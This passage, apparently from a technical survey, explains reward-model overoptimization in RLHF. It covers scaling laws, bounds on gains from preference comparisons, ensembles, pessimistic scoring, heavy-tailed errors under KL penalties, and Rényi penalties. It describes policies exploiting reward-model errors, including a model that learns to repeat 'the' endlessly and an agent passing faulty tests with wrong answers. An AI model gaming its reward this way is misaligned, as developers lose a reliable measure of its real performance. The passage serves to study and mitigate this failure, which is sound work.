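1. draws one output from the previous round's policy and one from the current policy, and asks which is better;
2. chooses the reward model that best combines a good fit to all comparisons with a large promised improvement over the current policy;
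3. tilts the base policy by the new scores.

The current policy favours outputs whose advantage over the previous policy is uncertain, so comparing the two policies' outputs reduces that uncertainty. As the policies improve, both outputs in a pair tend to be good, and the learner can find out which is better.

The regret over T rounds is of order κ^β · T^((β+1)/(β+2)), times a polynomial in R, ln T and the number of outputs. κ now measures how badly the base policy can underweight an output that people clearly prefer. The table leaves out the polynomial and assumes a million rounds and κ = 10,000.

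| β | Exponent of T | T to that power | κ^β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.505 | 1,070 | 1.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.556 | 2,150 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

For every β above zero, this regret grows faster than √T, and far faster than ln T, but the bound contains no exponential in R/β. Li and Yan conjecture, but don't prove, that no algorithm can remove the exponential without making regret grow faster with T.

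The result is useful only for short lists of outputs, because the bound grows polynomially with their number. Without a KL penalty, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound includes the square of the number of outputs times R√T. With 16 outputs, R = 1 and a million rounds, the bound is about 320,000, against a largest possible loss of a million. With 100 outputs it is about 11 million, which is more than the largest possible loss and so guarantees nothing. Li and Yan ran no experiments on either case, and they leave the extension to many prompts open.

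## Measuring how true reward falls under optimization

The guarantees for refitted reward models are uninformative for free text, so developers can find out only by experiment how far they can optimize a real language model before its true reward falls. These experiments need the true reward of thousands of outputs at every stage of optimization, and collecting that many human ratings would be very expensive.

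Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human raters by using a large reward model in their place. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, just as reward models are ordinarily trained on human choices, and could compute the true reward of any output.

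### Curves that rise and then fall

The gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the smaller reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions, and the gold model picked the better answer in 100,000 pairs. Gao and colleagues trained the smaller models on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for validation. They optimized the language model against each reward model, using best-of-n and reinforcement learning. They scaled true reward to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy.

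Predicted reward kept rising, while true reward rose, peaked and fell. If D is the KL divergence that the optimized policy has reached, these formulas fit the true reward:

Best-of-n: true reward = a√D − bD

Reinforcement learning: true reward = a√D − b√D · ln √D

The constant a sets how fast true reward rises at first, and b sets how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. Both differ by method and reward model. Under best-of-n, true reward peaks at √D = a/(2b), with a gain of a²/(4b). With made-up values of a = 0.8 and b = 0.16, the peak gain is 1.0 at D = 6.25. Best-of-n has a divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak occurs at n ≈ 1,400. At D = 25 the gain is zero. Halving b doubles the peak gain and quadruples the divergence at which it occurs.

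Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, a divergence of about 6. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, a divergence of about 10, and the formula predicted the new scores well. The formula for reinforcement learning must be wrong near D = 0, because its slope there is infinite, but the alternatives they tried extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant.

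Scores can be erratic on a single prompt. In one example, a reward model with 12 million parameters was used to choose answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a true reward of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned an answer about a tornado, with a much higher predicted reward but a true reward of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned an answer about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. Since a sponge is the usual answer, the gold model evidently makes errors on riddles too.

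Random noise in the scores doesn't by itself explain the fall. Suppose predicted reward is true reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves around zero. Gao and colleagues show that an output with predicted reward s then has an average true reward of

s · Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, true reward is half the predicted reward, so it rises whenever predicted reward does. True reward can fall only if the noise has heavier tails or the errors get worse as the policy moves away from the training outputs. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. The flawed output that turned up once in 1,000 draws in the earlier example was also an error that can make true reward fall.

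### What moves the peak

Larger reward models overoptimize less. For best-of-n, both constants, a and b, change smoothly with the number of parameters, roughly in proportion to its logarithm. For reinforcement learning, one value of a fits reward models of every size, and only b falls as the models get larger.

More comparisons also help, but Gao and colleagues found no equally simple formula for their effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training repeatedly on the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. Guessing gives a validation loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

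A language model with 6 billion parameters started from a higher true reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but true reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both. The gap between predicted and true reward was also nearly the same. Only two sizes were compared, so this is weak evidence that size has little effect on where the peak falls or how large the gap is.

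Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same true reward. Some changes to a policy increase its divergence without affecting reward, so we can't infer a safe divergence for one method from a safe divergence for the other. When Gao and colleagues plotted true reward against predicted reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty, the usual safeguard. It raised predicted reward at a given divergence but didn't measurably raise true reward. Its effect was like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

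The same formula predicts that refitting the reward model would increase true reward. If a developer covers a total distance √D in k equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each, the predicted gain is b√D · ln k, so going from one stage to four adds as much as going from four to sixteen. Gao and colleagues derived this result from simplifying assumptions and didn't test it experimentally. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also describes diminishing gains from repeated refitting.

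True reward can also fall when there is no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied direct preference optimization and two related methods. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to write summaries, using seven strengths of KL penalty, and used GPT-4 to compare the results with human-written summaries. As KL divergence increased, the win rate rose and then fell, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted this pattern well. With a weak penalty, models often did best after a quarter of the training data. The largest model showed little or no decline when trained with one of the related methods.

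### How much gain M comparisons allow

These experiments show how true reward depends on divergence but not how the best divergence depends on the number of comparisons. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a law that covers both.

Their theory uses a simplified world with a fixed list of possible outputs. The true rewards of these outputs are independent draws from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes any given output a suitable answer with probability p, independently of the others. Raters compare M pairs, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or of the prompts to come. The policy may use these comparisons in any way at all, with or without a reward model. Its gain in average true reward over a base policy that ignores rewards satisfies

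Gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(D, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where D is now the divergence budget. The bound is the same whether raters always pick the better output or choose with Bradley–Terry noise.

The proof has one half for each term in the minimum. The half for D starts from the base policy, whose choices have nothing to do with reward. For any t > 0, the average of exp(t · (reward − μ)) under this policy is therefore at most exp(t²σ²/2), the value for a bell curve. A standard inequality limits how much an average can change when the policy changes. For any quantity f, the average of f under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the old one. Setting f = t · (reward − μ) and dividing by t gives

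Gain ≤ D/t + tσ²/2

The right side is smallest at t = √(2D)/σ, where it equals σ√(2D). This explains the initial √D rise in Gao and colleagues' curves.

The part of the bound that depends on M comes from counting outputs. M comparisons involve at most 2M different outputs, of which on average at most 2pM suit a given prompt. An output that appeared in no comparison has an expected reward of μ, whatever the comparisons showed, so choosing it gains nothing on average. The policy therefore can't do better than pick the best compared output that suits the prompt, or an uncompared one if none is above average. The average of exp(t · gain) is at most the sum of the averages for the suitable compared outputs, plus 1 for the case where none is above average, so it is at most (1 + 2pM) · exp(t²σ²/2). Minimizing over t as before shows that the average gain is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

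Aouad and colleagues also show how to get close to this limit. Raters compare every pair among about √(2M) outputs to produce a complete ranking. The policy then picks the highest-ranked output from a random group of suitable ones, with the group small enough to keep the policy within its divergence budget. If the labels are noisy, the ranking uses each output's share of wins. For very large M and D, the gain is within a factor of √2 of the limit.

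The gap is wider at realistic sizes. With p = 0.1 and 50,000 comparisons, the upper bound allows a gain of 4.3σ if D is large enough. The construction ranks 316 outputs, of which about 32 suit a given prompt, and the best of 32 draws from a bell curve is on average only about 2.1σ above the mean.

Under the law, each further gain needs many more comparisons. The next table gives the ceiling for p = 0.1 when D is not the limit.

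| Comparisons | Compared outputs that suit a prompt, at most | Ceiling on the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | 3.0σ |
| 50,000 | 10,000 | 4.3σ |
| 5 million | 1 million | 5.3σ |
| 500 million | 100 million | 6.1σ |

Going from 50,000 to 500 million comparisons, a 10,000-fold increase, raises the ceiling by about 41 percent.

### Outputs that no one compared

The second half of the proof applies when predicted rewards replace missing feedback. A reward model can score every output on the list, including those no rater saw. But in this simplified setting, each output's reward is independent of the others, so the best possible score for an unrated output is the average, μ, which adds no information about that output.

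Real reward models do better than this because the rewards of different texts are related. If raters consistently prefer answers that cite a source, a reward model can reasonably raise the score of a new answer that cites one. Suppose true reward were a fixed linear function of 1,000 known features of the text. Many thousands of varied comparisons would then determine the weights well, so the model could score any output accurately and only the divergence budget would limit the gain. The logarithm of M in the theorem therefore depends on the assumption of independence.

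Aouad and colleagues allow for generalization only through p, which they call a stylized measure of how well preference data carries over from one prompt to another. On this reading, an "output" is a kind of answer that can suit many prompts, such as a short numbered list, rather than a particular text. The theory includes no method for sorting real texts into such kinds or for measuring p.

Overoptimization also can't happen in the simplified world. The proof of the lower bound scores each output by its expected true reward given the comparisons, so the average score of any policy's outputs equals their average true reward. A larger budget therefore can't lower true reward, though beyond a certain point it stops helping. The theorem can explain why gains level off, but not the fall that Gao and colleagues measured, which comes from errors in fitted reward models that the theorem leaves out.

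### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of real conversations and drew 600 answers to each from a language model with 4 billion parameters. The gold model compared these answers in 300 separate pairs per prompt, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons.

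They evaluated each reward model on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For every reward model, they tried many values of n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest true reward that best-of-n reached. They did the same with an idealized form of reinforcement learning, which reweights the 8,192 answers by a factor exponential in their scores. They then fitted curves of the form a + b · f(M), where a and b are constants, to the results at ten values of M between 600 and 300,000. The table gives the share of variance that each choice of f explains in four of the ten settings.

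| Reward model | Labels | Method | √(ln M) | ln M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | exact | best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | noisy | best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | exact | reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The experiments clearly rule out gains that grow like M or √M. They hardly distinguish √(ln M) from ln M, because over this range the two are nearly linear functions of each other. The difference in fit wasn't significant for the smallest reward model, and ln M fitted slightly better with noisy labels. But when extrapolated to 10,000 times as many comparisons, the √(ln M) curve predicts a further gain about 1.1 times the increase over the whole experiment, while the ln M curve predicts about 1.5 times.

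The fits also have a free intercept and slope, so they test the shape of the curve but not the size of the gain the theorem predicts. The smallest data set covered two prompts, and Aouad and colleagues added 300 comparisons with each new prompt, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of more comparisons from the benefit of more varied prompts.

The proof also doesn't explain the growth in reward that Aouad and colleagues measured, though their law may describe it well. Each training answer appeared in only one comparison. If the rewards of different texts were independent, such data would show only which answer in a pair is better. The better of two answers has an expected reward 0.56σ above average, so the gain could not exceed 0.56σ, however many separate pairs were used. Even that gain would be out of reach, because none of the evaluation answers appeared in training. The measured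 growth must therefore come from generalization between texts.

The curve still fitted even though the true rewards of answers to the four prompts Aouad and colleagues examined weren't normally distributed, with very bad answers more common than very good ones. It also held up when noise changed 33.6 percent of the labels. They didn't use human raters or train a policy, and they list both as next steps.

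### A budget that grows with the data

If the law holds, developers should let the divergence budget D grow like ln(pM). A smaller budget wastes some of the comparisons, and a larger one adds risk without gain. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify raising D by only about 2.3, which for best-of-n means drawing ten times as many samples per request.

The rule is hard to apply because nobody knows p. A value 100 times too high makes the budget 4.6 too large, a serious error when the right budget is about 9. A budget that suits best-of-n may also be too tight for reinforcement learning. Aouad and colleagues found the best n by looking at gold scores, which a developer with only human comparisons doesn't have. Such a developer could collect fresh human ratings at several values of D and stop increasing D when the ratings no longer improve.

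Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a related model in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They study objectives that judge an agent by the outcomes it brings about. Under their conditions, virtually any such objective leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophic outcomes, but limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount leads to valuable outcomes.

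### Ensembles

Another remedy is to train several reward models and distrust outputs on which they disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the random starting values of the last layer and the order of the data. They compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

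Suppose five reward models score a false answer 5, 0, 1, 0 and −1, and all score a decent answer close to 0.8. Averaging the scores ranks the false answer higher, because its mean is 1. Using the lowest score, or the mean minus half the variance, ranks the decent answer higher, because the false answer then gets −1 or −1.2.

Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and optimized a language model with 1.4 billion. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. With best-of-n up to n = 12,500, ensembles reached a final true reward about 30 percent higher than single reward models did when labels were clean, and about 75 percent higher when labels were noisy. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimization, but taking the mean did when labels were noisy.

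Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization without eliminating it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it and did not noticeably lower true reward. With a single reward model, preventing it required a weight of 0.2, which lowered true reward. So a KL penalty too small to prevent overoptimization with a single reward model can be enough with a better reward signal.

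Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less optimistic conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*, using human comparisons. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, which also determined the text each one saw. They then turned each model into five reward models. The 25 reward models of a given size had almost the same accuracy on ordinary validation data. In summarization, for example, the largest models averaged 71.4 percent with a standard deviation of 0.8. Yet two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different answers in best-of-16 more than half the time, in both summarization and dialogue.

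Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, so the lowest score in an ensemble is meaningless unless all members share the same zero. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

Ensembles of reward models with different pretraining did best. In summarization with best-of-n, the summary they chose beat the base policy's in 90 percent of cases, against 87.3 percent for ensembles that shared their pretraining and 85.3 percent for single models. True reward was measured with a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, which may make all three look better than they are. By this measure, true reward still fell in some reinforcement learning runs, most often for single models and least often for ensembles with different pretraining. Evaluation with an independent language model that hadn't been trained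 on the comparisons showed more overoptimization.

The remaining failures came from errors that all the reward models in an ensemble shared. In the helpfulness data, about 8 percent of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists. After optimization against an ensemble, about half the answers contained them. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was based on quality ratings, and they became shorter and left out numbers when it was based on factual consistency. The reward models all scored these changes as improvements, so disagreement between them didn't reveal the errors.

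Ensembles measure uncertainty well near the training data, but far from it the members may all extrapolate in the same wrong way. Adding members won't fix this, and Coste and colleagues found little improvement beyond four. Ensembles that need less compute have the same weakness in principle. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), for instance, uses one network with three output layers. In its experiments this improved on a single reward model, with which true reward rose and then fell during optimization.

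*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalizes outputs whose internal features are unusual compared with those of the base policy. Because the penalty depends on distance from the base policy's outputs instead of disagreement among reward models, it could in principle flag an output that every reward model overrates. But it can also penalize good outputs that are unusual.

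### Pessimistic scores

Using an ensemble's lowest score is a rough form of pessimism, which means choosing outputs by a lower bound on their quality instead of by the estimate itself. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove that a policy that maximizes the fitted reward can fail, while one that maximizes a pessimistic estimate is nearly optimal if the comparisons cover the outputs an optimal policy would choose.

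Suppose a reference answer has a score of 0. Raters compared a good answer, with a true reward of 1, to the reference 1,000 times and preferred it 731 times. They also compared 1,000 poor answers, each with a true reward of −2, to the reference once, and about 119 of these won by chance. The plain Bradley–Terry fit gives an answer that won its only comparison the highest score the model allows, so the policy picks one of these poor answers and gets a true reward 3 units lower than the good answer's.

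A pessimistic learner compares answers by how low their true rewards could plausibly be. For the good answer, that lower bound is 0.86, two standard errors below the estimate. The other answer has only a single win. An answer with a true reward as low as −2.9 would still win one comparison in twenty, so the lower bound for this answer is only about −2.9, and the learner picks the good answer.

Pessimism requires the comparisons to cover only the outputs that the best policy would produce, not those of every policy the optimizer might try. According to *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic* (Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024), plain maximization needs the broader coverage, which data for language models are unlikely to provide.

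The main obstacle is computation, because finding a lower bound for the score of every possible output is practical for linear models but not for large neural networks. The self-play method therefore searches for a reward model that fits the comparisons and gives the current policy a low average reward relative to reference answers. It then improves the policy against that model and repeats. Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues prove that this converges to a near-optimal policy under the weaker kind of coverage, and they report competitive benchmark results for a 7-billion-parameter language model.

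Some pessimistic methods also require knowing which policy produced the compared outputs, and developers who use public data often lack this information. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) removes this requirement for direct preference optimization. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes replacing the single score with a probability distribution over rewards and deriving a cautious score from it. If that distribution is a bell curve, guarding against moderately worse distributions with a KL penalty is equivalent to subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean reward, one of the rules Coste and colleagues tested.

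None of these methods can exceed Aouad and colleagues' upper bound under its assumptions, because the bound holds for any use of the comparisons. They can prevent true reward from falling after its peak and bring the policy closer to the bound. They can't identify a good output unlike any the raters have judged, because pessimism gives it a low score, so the policy isn't trained to produce it.

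## Rare, very large errors under a KL penalty

Developers commonly rely on a KL penalty to limit the damage from reward-model errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examine whether this works when the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write an output's predicted reward as its true reward plus an error, with no upper limit on either.

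### Light and heavy tails

An error distribution has a heavy tail if the chance that the error exceeds t eventually falls more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a. Otherwise its tail is light. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails, while the lognormal distribution and power laws such as 1/t² have heavy ones.

The definition matters because KL divergence depends on the logarithm of a probability ratio. Suppose a policy has a small probability α of producing an output whose error exceeds t. Predicted reward then rises by at least about αt, and the KL divergence is at most about α · ln(1/P), where P is the chance of such an error under the base policy. Each unit of predicted reward therefore requires at most about ln(1/P)/t of KL divergence.

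| Chance that the error exceeds t | Cost at t = 10 | Cost at t = 100 | Cost at t = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t² (heavy) | 0.46 | 0.092 | 0.014 |
| e^(−t) (light) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| about e^(−t²/2), as for a normal distribution (light) | 5 | 50 | 500 |

When the reward model's errors have a heavy tail, a policy can get more predicted reward with less KL divergence by relying on rarer, larger errors. The divergence needed for a given gain in predicted reward falls towards zero as the errors grow.

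### High predicted reward at almost no KL cost

Suppose the chance that the base policy's error exceeds t is 1/t², for t of at least 1. Outputs with errors above 1,000,000 then have a total probability of 10⁻¹² under the base policy. A new policy produces them with probability 0.001 and makes all other outputs slightly rarer, without changing the proportions within either group. Its KL divergence is

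0.001 · ln(0.001/10⁻¹²) + 0.999 · ln(0.999/(1 − 10⁻¹²)) = 0.0207 − 0.0010 = 0.0197

Predicted reward rises by at least about 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000. The actual rise is about 2,000, because errors above t = 1,000,000 average 2t under this distribution. The same calculation with other thresholds shows that divergence can fall while predicted reward rises.

| Error threshold t | Base probability | New probability | KL divergence | Rise in predicted reward, at least about |
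|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 0.01 | 0.13 | 100 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | 0.020 | 1,000 |
| 10⁸ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.0001 | 0.0027 | 10,000 |
| 10¹⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.00001 | 0.00034 | 100,000 |

Kwa and colleagues prove that if predicted reward is heavy-tailed with a finite average, then for any reward level and any divergence limit, some policy has an average predicted reward above that level and a divergence below that limit. Average predicted reward minus β times the divergence therefore has no upper bound for any penalty weight β. The result covers language models because the reward depends only on the finished text, and a model that writes token by token can produce any distribution over texts.

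If true reward has a light tail, a divergence D near zero keeps its average close to the base policy's. For a normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, the change is at most σ√(2D), or 0.2σ at a divergence of 0.0197, by the inequality behind the √D law of Aouad and colleagues. This bound holds even if the errors depend on true reward. If they are independent of it, outputs with huge errors have the same average true reward as the base policy's outputs, and the change is exactly zero.

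"Catastrophic" here means that all the optimization is wasted, not that true reward collapses. But a small divergence can still allow rare disasters. If the base policy causes a disaster once in 10¹² outputs and the new policy causes one once in 1,000, the divergence is also only 0.02. The limit of 0.2σ doesn't apply there, because it assumes that very bad outcomes are as rare as in a normal distribution.

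The trick fails if the error is normally distributed. With a standard deviation of 1, the chance that the error exceeds 1,000,000 is about e^(−5×10¹¹), and raising that chance to 0.001, for the same gain of 1,000, requires a divergence of about 500 million. A divergence of 0.0197 can raise the average error by at most 0.2. This limit doesn't apply to a heavy-tailed error, because the proof of the limit uses the average of exp(t · error), which is then infinite for every t above zero.

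The theorem shows that such policies exist but not that training finds them. A training run that samples from its current policy would almost never sample an output with a base probability of 10⁻¹². Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both keep growing under a fixed penalty. They are more worried about systems that adjust the penalty to hold divergence at a target. Such a system can still raise predicted reward by making its worst errors larger, and it can offset the added divergence by letting its other answers get worse.

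One experiment tested that setup on a language model with a billion parameters and a target KL divergence of 0.5. It used a reward model's score as the true reward and added an artificial heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. Early completions were reasonable, but later ones repeated "the" very many times, and predicted reward passed a billion. According to the paper, clipping the rewards would have prevented this.

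### When true reward can rise without limit

If true reward and error are independent and both have light tails, the average true reward of the best penalized policy grows without bound as the penalty weight β approaches zero. The theorem also assumes that true reward has no upper limit and that predicted reward has a continuous distribution.

If a reward model's errors are independent of true reward, the policy that is best under a KL penalty with weight β gains as much true reward as it would with an exact reward model. This policy multiplies each output's base probability by exp(predicted reward/β), which equals exp(true reward/β) · exp(error/β), and under independence the second factor doesn't change the distribution of true reward. For example, suppose true reward and error are independent and normal, each with standard deviation 1. At β = 0.25, true reward rises by 4, predicted reward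 rises by 8, and the divergence from the base policy is 16. At β = 0.125, the figures are 8, 16 and 64. The errors double the divergence needed for a given gain in true reward, but true reward still rises as β falls.

The theorem requires tails lighter than every exponential. If the chance of an error above t is e^(−t), then for β below 1 the penalized objective again has no maximum, because raising the predicted reward by one unit raises the divergence by only one unit.

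A similar contrast appears without a KL penalty if the system picks at random among outputs whose predicted reward exceeds a threshold. Suppose true reward is standard normal and the independent error exceeds t with probability 1/t². The selected outputs then have an average true reward of about 0.2 at a threshold of 10 and 0.02 at a threshold of 100. With a standard normal error, the averages would be about 5 and 50. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) likewise proves that the tail of the distribution of the gap between goal and measure determines whether overoptimizing the measure is useless or harmful.

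Real errors probably depend on true reward. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true reward is standard normal, and the error is normal with standard deviation 2 when true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true reward. Yet nearly all outputs with very high predicted reward have a large error and a true reward between −1 and 1, so their average true reward approaches 1 instead of growing. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but selecting for high predicted reward favours outputs near the top of that range.) Kwa and colleagues think such dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall although reward models seem to have light tails. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a dependent case in which a lighter-tailed error makes the true goal fall to zero faster.

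The same thing can happen on tasks with checkable answers. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study best-of-n when the scores of correct and incorrect answers each follow a normal distribution. If the correct answers have the higher average (μ_c > μ_w) but the incorrect ones vary more (σ_w > σ_c), best-of-n at first improves with n and then gets worse. The incorrect answers catch up at roughly

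n = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

If correct answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and incorrect answers score 0 on average, this value is about 3,000 when the standard deviation for incorrect answers is 1.25 and about 7 when it is 1.5. Yano and colleagues report that real reward-model scores are consistent with this theory. Overoptimization can therefore happen without heavy tails, though heavy tails make it much harder to prevent with a KL penalty.

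### Looking for the tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one built on Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha with 7 billion. They measured predicted rewards, since errors aren't observable, and reasoned that a light tail in the total strongly suggests a light tail in the error. They looked for extreme scores in three ways:

- They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens.
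- They had Llama 2 7B-chat write 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens and scored them with Starling.
- They used Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a search method designed for finding adversarial prompts, to look for token sequences that Starling scores as highly as possible.

The Pythia scores on random tokens and the Starling scores on Llama's text both looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens included one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail, but Llama's text is closer to what a policy would produce.

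The adversarial search found a sequence that scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for Llama's own text. The sequence's log-probability under Llama was about −1,340, so producing it 1 percent of the time would lead to a divergence of 13.35 and raise average reward by only 0.026. Choosing the best-scoring 1 in 630,000 of Llama's own outputs would lead to the same divergence and raise reward far more. By contrast, the table for an error tail of 1/t² had a gain of 1,000 for a divergence of 0.02.

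A sample of 16,000 outputs gives little information about events rarer than about one in 16,000, and the search for high scores covered only a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. The results for these two models may not hold for others. Strictly speaking, a model with a limited input length can't have a heavy tail, because it has a finite number of inputs and therefore a maximum score. The practical question is whether its scores follow a heavy-tailed curve up to very large values.

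Estimates of a tail's shape are also unreliable. Statisticians often summarize the shape with a tail index, which is 0.5 for the 1/t² tail and zero for a normal one. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, tested such estimates on scores from a toxicity classifier. With 2,000 prompts per condition, adding noise to a language model's input seemed to raise the index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. Scores between 0 and 1 gave indices of about 0.9 to 1.2, which fell to around zero or slightly below when Zhou converted the scores to an unbounded scale.

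By the formula Zhou uses, estimating the tail index from the highest 1 percent of 16,000 scores would give a standard error of about 0.08. That is small enough to rule out a tail like 1/t² but not one with an index of 0.1. An index of zero doesn't prove that the tail is light, because the lognormal distribution has an index of zero and a heavy tail. Zhou also points out that Kwa and colleagues didn't fit a parametric model of the tail or check whether their estimate was stable.

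Later measurements of learned reward models mostly agree with theirs. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) reports that the upper tails of scores fit a normal curve across various prompts and models, even where the rest of the distribution is skewed. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, say that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. However, training a policy to exploit one made its scores heavier-tailed, so a measurement made before optimization may not hold afterwards.

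These measurements all concern learned scores for text. Comparable ones for rewards from tests, graders or agents' environments seem to be missing, but some cases can be settled by reasoning. A test that returns pass or fail gives a bounded reward, which can't have a heavy tail. For any reward between 0 and 1, a KL divergence of 0.02 from the base policy can change the average by at most 0.1. An agent can still learn to pass a faulty test with wrong answers, but only by moving further from the base policy. Rewards that count events or money have no such limit. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, because financial returns are known to be heavy-tailed. Clipping its reward would remove the tail, but the agent would then have no reason to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one.

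### Penalizing large probability ratios

Another remedy is to replace KL with a measure that more heavily penalizes outputs the base policy almost never produces. Zhang and colleagues use Rényi divergence. Its order-2 form is the logarithm of the average ratio of new-policy to base-policy probability, taken over the new policy's outputs. For the policy that moves probability 0.001 onto errors above 1,000,000, this is ln(0.001 × 10⁹ + 1), or about 13.8, while the KL divergence is 0.02. For the last row of the earlier table it is 23, so this penalty rises as the errors become rarer and larger.

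Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting Rényi divergence also limits the rise in predicted reward when reward tails fall off like exp(−t^θ). This includes heavy tails, where θ is below 1, but not power laws. They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on artificially heavy-tailed rewards. They made these by raising a reward model's scores to powers of up to 10 while keeping the signs, which left the ranking of outputs unchanged. The score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but typically rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties.

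### A wrong objective and a vast set of outcomes

A capable agent can also do badly when rewards are bounded and no error is extreme. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* models a designer who has a true reward between −1 and 1 for every possible outcome and gives the agent a fixed prediction of that reward. The agent knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest average predicted reward, with no KL penalty.

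Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy define catastrophe by comparison with two agents that don't know what the designer wants. The first also knows nothing about the environment. It is useless but does little harm, like a robot with random controls that falls over and lies there. The second knows the environment well and pursues a goal unrelated to the designer's, so it may change the world in ways that no one wants. Performance is catastrophic if the average true reward is below a threshold V, set between the averages for these two agents.

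The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that they are unrelated to what the agent is able to bring about. To keep the average true reward at V or above, the predicted reward must then carry at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

(1/q) · [ V log₂(V/b) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − b)) ]

Here b is the average true reward that an agent with an unrelated goal achieves, plus half the standard deviation of that reward. The number q is the chance, averaged over environments, that an agent trying for the most attainable outcome achieves it.

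With V = 0.5 and b = 0.01, the bracket is 2.3 bits. If q is one in a million, the designer must supply at least 2.3 million bits. A comparison between two outcomes carries at most one bit, so if comparisons are the only source, the designer needs at least 2.3 million of them. The factor 1/q arises because most of the outcomes that the designer marks as good turn out to be unreachable, so the list of good outcomes has to be very long. The paper suggests that describing a single outcome could take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

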